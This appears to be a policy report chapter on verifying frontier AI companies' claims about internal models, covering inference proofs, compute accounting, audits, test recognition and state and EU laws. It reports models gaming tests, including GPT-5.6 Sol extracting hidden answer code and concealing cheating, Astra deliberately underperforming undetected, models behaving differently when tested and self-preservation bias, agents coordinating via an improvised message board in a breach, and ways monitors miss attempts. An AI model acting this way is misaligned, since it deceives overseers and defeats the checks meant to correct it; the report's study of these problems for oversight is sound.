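Proof systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to a whole model. The company first commits to the weights and to the intermediate numbers in the calculation. The random numbers used in the checks come from a hash of those commitments, so the company can't tailor its errors to pass. Extra randomness hides the weights from anyone who reads the proof.

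Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve and a post titled *Progress on provable inference for large language models* in early November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), the post lists "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements" among the possible uses. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that outside evaluators could use the system to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the company offers to the public.

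Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
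| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Sending a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with running the model normally | About 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is a large improvement in speed. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model.

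A 72-fold overhead is too high to prove every reply, but a company could prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add about 0.7% to the computation needed to generate them all. If another model had produced 1% of the replies, 300 proofs would reveal this with 95% probability, as with log segments.

FlashProve can't yet do this for real internal work because it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and a coding agent can easily read more than that in a single file. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and it hides a model's weights but not its architecture.

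### What a valid FlashProve proof leaves open

By default, FlashProve checks only one token of a reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, warns that proving part of a reply doesn't authenticate the rest. An optional mode checks every token but accepts deviations from the model's top choice, so its value depends on how much deviation the settings allow. Ticong adds that the person checking must get the model's commitment from someone trustworthy. For the September model, that could be the assessor, who would publish the hash with the test results.

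A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves a different calculation from the one companies normally run. Language models usually use floating-point numbers, which a computer has to round at almost every step, and proving this rounding takes an enormous amount of computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that it would take 33.87 hours to prove one token's passage through a single block of a 14-billion-parameter model. With whole numbers, the same step took about 95 seconds, which is roughly 1,300 times faster. Designers of proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first.

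The converted model usually picks the same next token, but not always. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, cites Anthropic's finding that FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit model had different top choices at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had a 7% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every token. An honest company that runs its models normally therefore can't prove its replies exactly.

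Solberg describes Sable, a proof system for companies that run the whole-number model itself. It covers whole replies, including the model's random choices among likely tokens, and Solberg tested it on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Generating a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had a perplexity 8.3% higher than the original. A company may not want to give its engineers a worse model so that outsiders can check it.

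Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so they suit open models and audits by people whom the company trusts with some information. Each proof takes up 106 to 477 MiB.

Song instead leaves the company's floating-point model unchanged. The proof checks randomly chosen calculations and accepts small rounding differences. At the default settings, however, a company could skip just under half of the computation without failing the check. Catching a company that skips a tenth raises the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073. The preprint reports complete proofs for models with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than any frontier model, and there is little sign of independent testing so far.

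Committing to the intermediate numbers and opening only a few of them on request takes much less time than producing a complete proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, while a complete proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The method is faster because it replaces a cryptographic guarantee with an assumption, supported by experiments, that different models produce clearly different intermediate numbers.

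None of these systems protects a company's internal models today. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use it in its products, and Ticong notes that the published code is an unmaintained research artefact. Infobae and noze mention a commercial rival, Attestable, which claims at least 53 tokens per second but hasn't released anything that would let others repeat its benchmarks.

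### Testing whether two models are the same

A hash comparison is sometimes too strict, because the hash changes when a company converts a model's weights to another number format or rearranges them to run on different chips, even if the model behaves almost identically. A statistical test compares the behaviour of the two versions instead.

The simplest test gives both models the same question many times. If the tested model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the one in use 60%, about 350 answers from each are usually enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 70% and 69% takes about 33,000 from each. Better tests compare whole answers to many questions, and they can catch discrepancies without the company's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to examine 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave a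 different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published.

A test that finds no difference is weaker evidence, because two models could agree on every question the assessor asks and still respond differently to a rare trigger phrase. A company could also recognise the assessor's account and send requests from it to the right model. Song points out that the output text alone won't reveal a substitution that affects only a small share of requests.

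Assessors can learn more if the company records something about each calculation as it happens. The method in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact fingerprint of a model's activations. Someone with the same model can rerun the request and compare fingerprints, which can expose a changed model, prompt or number format. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

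Song rejects such fingerprints for public use because the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to pick tokens, and customers of a closed model have none of these. But an embedded assessor could rerun requests on the company's machines, where all three are available. This makes recomputation a much better choice than zero-knowledge proofs for many internal checks. FAR.AI's summary mentions a recent prototype that handles the rounding differences, and separate work on logging requests securely so that someone can rerun a sample later.

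### Proofs of training data and training history

Internal models change often. If the company trains the September model for another two weeks, its hash will no longer match the earlier one, and the assessor will want to know what happened in between. A proof of training would show that the new weights came from the old ones through a particular training process on a particular dataset.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed an early way for a company to prove that it did the training it claims. The company saves checkpoints during training, along with the data it used between them. The assessor loads one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Repeating 10 stretches out of 1,000 takes about 1% of the computation of the original run. Because of rounding, an honest repeat never matches exactly, so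 the assessor must allow some tolerance. Later researchers found ways to forge sequences of checkpoints that stayed within that tolerance without doing the training.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a check on the training data. A model tends to predict passages better just after training on them. If the company says it used certain passages just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should have a lower perplexity on them than on similar passages it never saw. If there is no difference, the company probably didn't use them. The paper's checks caught the known forgeries. Showing that the company used nothing else is much harder, because a few hundred planted examples among billions would hardly affect these measurements but could still teach the model a hidden behaviour.

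Researchers have since tried to remove the tolerance that forgers exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded how each number was rounded so that a different type of GPU could repeat the training exactly, and tested this on small models. Others have built systems for zero-knowledge proofs of training. One of them, Kaizen (2024), took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. A frontier model is at least tens of thousands of times larger and trains for many thousands of steps, so this method won't be practical for a run like Astra's any time soon.

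For now, an assessor who wants to understand those two extra weeks would do better to have the company commit to the data and code in advance, and then to rerun a few segments of the training on the assessor's own hardware. This gives good evidence about most of the training, but not about a small amount of data hidden within it.

### Accounting for computing power

The methods so far apply only to models that the company has disclosed. An assessor can look for undisclosed models by examining the company's use of computing power, because training a large model uses many chips for weeks.

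Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a company declares this training run and has 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. Those chips can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which leaves about 7 × 10²⁴ unexplained. Failed runs and internal use might account for all of the unexplained operations, but that many operations would also be enough to train an undeclared model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. An assessor would want to see records of how the company used them.

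This comparison depends on the company's own records of how busy its chips were. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed getting the evidence from the chips instead, though the full scheme hasn't been implemented. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the snapshots on a random sample of chips, and the company would have to produce a training history that explained them. If an undeclared run used 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, because inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about.

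Newer proposals try to avoid changing the chips. FAR.AI's summary describes early work on identifying what a chip is doing from its power consumption. Power readings are coarse, so they give an assessor less detail but also expose fewer of the company's secrets. They are also taken from outside the machine, so the company can't falsify them just by changing its software.

Mauricio Baker of RAND has outlined another approach, based on memory. An assessor could fill 76 of a chip's 80 gigabytes with random data, then ask at an unpredictable moment for a hash of that data combined with a new random number. If the time limit is too short for the company to fetch the data from elsewhere, a chip that returns the hash in time must be holding the data, which leaves too little room for a large model. A chip full of random data can't do much useful work, so this would suit a company that wanted to prove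 its chips were idle, for example during a training pause like OpenAI's in August.

### One claim, from the September test to October's work

Several narrower claims connect the September test to the model that staff use in October, and each needs its own tool.

| What the assessor needs to establish | Tool | State in late 2026 | Main remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested file hasn't changed | Cryptographic commitment | In wide use, though not routine for internal models | The assessor hashed the file that was tested |
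| The published score came from that file | Attested test in an enclave | Prototype with a small model | The chipmaker's keys and hardware are sound |
| A particular server loaded the file | Hardware attestation | In use, but difficult with the largest models | The company hasn't tampered with the machine |
| A particular reply came from the file | Recomputation or a zero-knowledge proof | Prototypes | The rounding tolerance is right, or the whole-number model is close enough |
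| A newer version came from disclosed training | Proof of training | Experiments with small models | No small set of harmful data slipped through |
| No other chips run an untested model | Computing records, power readings or memory tests | Ordinary records in use; the rest are early experiments or proposals | The list of chips is complete |

An embedded assessor could check much of this now with commitments and recomputation alone. The assessor would hash the checkpoint in September before testing it. At the end of October, the company would commit to its log of internal requests, and the assessor would then pick 300 at random and rerun them on the September checkpoint. To decide how much difference to allow, the assessor could first run that checkpoint on two different machines and compare the results.

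The claim might be only partly true. If 90 of the 300 replies came from a newer checkpoint, the assessor could report that the September test covers about 70% of October's requests, give or take five percentage points. That would be more useful to readers than a "no", and the company would know which checkpoint to have tested next.

The assessor should also hash the model's instructions, its list of tools, its permissions and the settings of its monitors. If an engineer later gave the model access to the training code, the hash of the weights would still match, but this one wouldn't. Companies change such settings often, so they would have to agree with the assessor beforehand which changes require a new test.

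At the highest assurance level, continuous checks on the chips would help find requests that the company never logged. For now, an assessor has to compare more ordinary records, including electricity bills, which show roughly how heavily the chips were used. If the company's invoices list 12,000 chips but its job-scheduling software lists only 11,000, the assessor should ask to see the other 1,000.

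## From verified facts to a judgement of safety

Suppose an assessor's report on a company's internal coding agent gets these facts right: staff use the same checkpoint that the assessor tested, the agent attempted no sabotage in 2,000 test tasks, and the company's monitor caught 57 of the 60 sabotage attempts that the assessor planted. The report concludes that the agent is safe to use on the training pipeline, but that conclusion could still be false.

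A sample of tasks without sabotage doesn't rule out many attempts when the agent is used at scale. After 2,000 such tasks, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate in tasks like these is below about 0.15%. If staff give the agent a million tasks a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 attempts a month, and a monitor that misses 5% of them would let 50 through. Whether 50 a month is tolerable depends on how much damage each could do, which the assessor can't determine by rechecking the original facts.

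The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves at work as it did in the test, that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, and that nobody has changed the agent or the monitor since. If the conclusion is false, one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

A company's conclusion can also be right when its evidence is too weak to support it. METR agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

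### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of abstraction error, or ways to mistake one part of a company for the whole.

The first is portfolio blindness. Suppose the coding agent passes every test, while a research copy that no longer refuses any request writes practice tasks for the next model. Those tasks could teach the next model a bad habit, and a report on the coding agent would not reveal it.

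Settings can also change after the test, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. Suppose the monitor rates each action from 0 to 100 for suspicion and pages someone at 50. With that threshold, it caught 57 of 60 planted attempts in the test. Engineers who are tired of false alarms then raise the threshold to 80. The agent and the monitor still have the same weights, but the monitor might now page someone for only 35 of those 60 attempts.

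A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. Suppose one agent can read the company's secret keys but can't reach the internet, and another can upload software packages but can't read any keys. An assessor who tests each agent alone will correctly find that it can't leak a key. But if both can write to the same folder, the first can leave a key there for the second to upload. This is plausible, given that OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board before the Hugging Face breach.

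The last error is to assume that a company is secure because its product is. Staff might reach an internal model only through an interface that blocks requests for exploits, and tests might confirm that it does. But if hundreds of staff accounts can read the storage that holds the model's weights, a thief with one stolen password could copy the weights and run the model without any filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

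To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. For example, an auditor who knows which engineers can change the monitor's threshold, and whether they have to tell anyone, can better judge whether last month's test still applies.

### Systems that behave differently under test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody moves the steering wheel. The software used signs like this to determine when to run the emission controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate, and repeating the test would have produced another pass, but it was a mistake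 to assume that the cars would behave the same way on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that made its cars behave differently during emissions tests. A language model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever scores well. An inspector would then find no line of code responsible for the behaviour.

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of all six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time. This doesn't show that the difference affected the models' behaviour.

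*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured test recognition more directly at OpenAI. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read GPT-5.2's transcripts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and from six sets of tests, and judged whether each transcript came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the set, and 5.38% of the ordinary ones. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, often made the tests recognisable.

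A model that can recognise a test when asked may not be thinking about being tested while taking one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of samples from ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues' remedy is to take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of replies that contain a given misbehaviour is their forecast of how common it will be after release. They evaluated this method on four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Tests built from prompts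 that had made earlier models misbehave were right 54% of the time.

The simulation was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used the browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The method is also likely to miss failures that are too rare for the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

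An internal coding agent is harder to simulate because it uses tools that depend on the state of the company's systems. The researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. This model had several aids, including the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past responses. A judge model shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time. OpenAI produced these results itself, but an embedded assessor with the same logs could repeat the experiment.

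### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, but the hazards may also have been more obvious in the episodes that looked like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it then did the hazardous task.

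Researchers can try to determine whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations to increase or reduce that awareness. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing awareness lowered the measured self-preservation bias of one Llama-based model from 56.7% to 39.9%, while trying to reduce it left the bias nearly unchanged. The model rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there may have been little awareness to remove. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that such an intervention may alter the behaviour directly rather than through the model's awareness of the test.

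What the model thinks the test is for also matters. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* that Qwen3-32B complied with requests in a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities than when it suspected a test of its boundaries. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, as well as safer.

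A developer's own *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, so assessors can't rule out recognition by checking that the model never mentions a test. Sometimes the right response is to withhold a verdict. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

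A low score on a test of dangerous skills can also mean that the model deliberately underperformed or that the testers did too little to draw out its abilities. OpenAI has found that Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio had four business days to test Astra's biological capabilities before release. An internal team that spent months on the same model might elicit much stronger performance.

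### Three results from one test of GPT-5.6 Sol

People can agree on what a model did in a test and still disagree about what it can do. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

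| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The way METR counts cheating can have such a large effect because it changes the success rate on the longest tasks. Suppose Sol attempted ten tasks of a certain length, solved three fairly, failed three and cheated on four. Its success rate would be 30% if METR counted the cheating as failure, 50% if it excluded those attempts and 70% if it counted them as successes. The time horizon would be shorter than the length of those tasks in the first case, equal to it in the second and longer in the third. Excluding the cheating also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which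 is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

The best way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting it as failure may underestimate Sol's skill at software, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score mixes that skill with the ability to find loopholes. That ability does matter, though, when the question is whether an agent could break out of a test network.

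METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable judgement, but it relies partly on the company's own figures, and the time horizon contributes little to it.

The model's visible faults are just as open to interpretation. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught half, recording 50 incidents. If its successor had five recorded incidents, it may have misbehaved only 10 times, with monitors still catching half, or it may have misbehaved 100 times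 and evaded them 95 times. An assessor would need to test the monitors to find out which had happened.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A model with a very long time horizon on software tasks may therefore still be poor at the parts of research that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

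### How long a finding lasts

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time the review was published, 16 weeks after the date it covers, Anthropic had finished training newer models. If a company replaces its main internal model every month, an assessment that takes four months will describe a model that staff no longer use.

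New information can also change a company's finding, and people who rely on the old one may then be more confident than the company is. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

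Validity conditions like those Brundage and colleagues propose would flag a finding for review as soon as something material changed. Aviation already has a similar rule, under which an organisation must amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

There is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system are material. If a finding depends on 20 settings and each independently has a 5% chance of changing in a given month, all 20 will stay the same in about 36% of months (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If any change made the finding lapse, it would lapse in most months, and staff might start ignoring the warnings. A better condition would allow small changes. For example, raising the monitor's threshold from 50 to 52 might need only a note in the file, while raising it to 80 would require a new test.

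Software can compare the settings with these conditions every hour, so people would rely on an expired finding for an hour instead of a few months. But this monitoring only catches changes someone thought to look for. Two more weeks of training could give a model a dangerous new skill without altering any setting on the list. A condition on the model version would at least show that the old test no longer applied. Someone also has to act on the warning, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June showed.

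### False reassurance

An audit can do harm if people rely on it for more than it covers. Volkswagen's cars had passed official tests, which presumably made buyers and regulators less suspicious than the company's word alone would have. An AI company could make the same mistake about itself. Suppose an audit leads engineers to fix several weaknesses in an AI agent, which reduces the chance of a serious accident per task by a quarter. If this encourages managers to give the agent twice as many tasks, the expected number of serious accidents rises by half.

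Audits can also become less useful as companies get used to them. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, in which companies aim for whatever the auditor measures, such as the number of pipeline changes with a reviewer's name on them.

Auditors' main protection against false reassurance is to publish each conclusion with its assurance level, the scope of the audit and anything they couldn't examine. "The agent is safe" would become something like "We found no sabotage by this version in three weeks of testing, assuming the company's logs are complete." METR did this in its report on Sol. It disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and said readers therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

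This only helps people who see the qualifications, which tend to be dropped when a finding is repeated. Within days, METR's loosely worded range for the speed-up at Anthropic was being described as a confidence interval. Putting the most important untested assumption in the same sentence as the conclusion would make the assumption harder to leave out. It would also help if companies agreed not to summarise an audit as a pass, because a pass has no obvious scope or expiry date.

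Stating an audit's limits only partly answers the objection, but abandoning audits wouldn't remove the danger of false reassurance. Companies would still describe their models as safe, and they seldom list their untested assumptions when they do.

### What a verified fact supports

Verified facts can rule out particular failures. For example, a match between the chip-scheduling records and the monitoring logs shows that no recorded training run went unmonitored. Findings about behaviour can do this too, though less conclusively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise from test results much beyond the settings of the test. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. That makes one especially worrying explanation for such behaviour less likely, though it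 doesn't make the models safe, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

Verified facts are even better at exposing false claims, because one counterexample can be enough. A single unmonitored run would refute the claim that monitoring covers every run. Verification can also catch smaller errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In a small survey, an error like that can change how strong the result looks, and readers of the published summary could not have found it.

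A small check can expose a false claim. The West Virginia University road tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure covered only three cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW. That was too few to certify a fleet, but the Volkswagens emitted so much more on the road than in the laboratory that regulators began asking the company why.

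## Regulators, legal duties and employees who speak up

When regulators first asked why its cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the company kept doing so for about a year, and admitted to using software to cheat the tests only once regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its next models for sale. The researchers who ran the road tests couldn't have forced that admission, because they had no power over what Volkswagen sold.

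A government can compel an AI company to report, punish it for lying and demand its records, none of which METR or Apollo can do. Each of these powers can make the company's statements more credible.

### What a legal duty adds to a company's word

In the earlier example, companies with low test scores could hide among companies that hadn't run the test. A law requiring each company to report every test result, or declare that it had run no tests, would make this illegal. But a company that expects a bad result could still avoid reporting one by not running the test, so lawmakers may have to require the test as well.

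A penalty makes a false statement more expensive. Suppose a false assurance is worth $50 million in sales, and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it. A fine of $1 million reduces the expected gain by only $200,000, but a fine of $600 million reduces it by $120 million, so the company would do better to tell the truth.

A power to demand records raises the chance of discovery above 20%. It also helps with careless companies that believe their own false assurances. A fine for falsehood won't deter them, but an official who reads the records could still find the error.

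### What four laws require about internal models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have largely copied it. In all three states, most duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

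| Law | What the company reports about internal models | Who sees it | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Its approach to risks from internal use; summaries of its own assessments of them | The public sees the approach; the state's emergency office sees the summaries | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | The public sees the approach; an office in the Department of Financial Services sees the summaries | Nobody routinely | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
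| Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The same | The public sees the approach; the state's emergency agency sees the summaries | An independent auditor, once a year | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | For models going on sale, how the company uses them, including to build or test other models | The European Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

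The state laws require a company to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but this wording doesn't itself require the company to do an assessment. The duty to assess comes mostly from the company's own published framework, which must describe how it handles these risks. In California, the company can choose a different "reasonable schedule" for the summaries. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state office to agree to the schedule. Officials in all three states must review reports of serious incidents, but the laws don't require them to review the summaries.

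A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, which gives its promises some legal force. The company can still change its promises, but to drop one like Anthropic's pause pledge, it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Because companies can be fined for not following their frameworks, a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise as little as possible.

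All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The prohibition isn't limited to official filings, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. The laws exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company might sincerely announce that its controls are adequate, but a court could find the announcement unreasonable if nobody had tested them. The state would still have to show that the statement was false, which is hard if it was too vague to check.

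The state fines are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest company covered takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million.

The European rules provide stronger checks on companies but cover internal models more narrowly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) that the EU AI Act requires companies to make disclosures directly to regulators. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out what to disclose. Measure 7.1 covers how the company has used a model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, including for giving it misleading information. But these duties mainly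 concern models that a company puts on the market, so a company that kept its most capable model purely for its own research might never have to report on it.

### Would the June alert have counted?

The state laws also require companies to report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days after discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the alert that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June had counted, a report would have been due on 30 June under the 72-hour rule, a week before the events that METR and Redwood examined. Under California's rule, it would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

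It's doubtful that the alert counted. Most of the categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining one covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board to move through its network during a test of hacking skill. Lawyers could argue about whether this was deception and how much it increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company that privately decides an incident didn't qualify doesn't have to tell anyone, which makes the early warnings that outsiders most need the easiest to leave out.

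### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to add a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from self-reported compliance to verification. The governor signed the act in July 2026, but audits don't start until 1 January 2028.

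Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, without taking notes or copies. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

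This should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. An auditor could check, for example, whether staff carried out the assessments of internal use that the framework promised. But the audit is about compliance, so a company that promises to review 10% of changes to its training pipeline, and does so, could pass even if 10% is far too low. The auditor may also have to examine some of the company's safety claims, because the audit covers the ban on false statements. It is unclear how deeply auditors will examine those claims.

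The act's rules on independence resemble the old system in Gujarat more than the reformed one, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor can still hope to be hired again next year. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the term covers an auditor whose parent company sells consulting to the developer. The act also doesn't require a developer to disclose that it dismissed an auditor before the report was finished.

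The company also makes the redactions, and the state receives the redacted version. METR can object publicly when Anthropic removes too much, but the act gives Illinois auditors no such right, and the company can impose confidentiality requirements on them. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. An investigator with a subpoena might therefore be able to get the full report.

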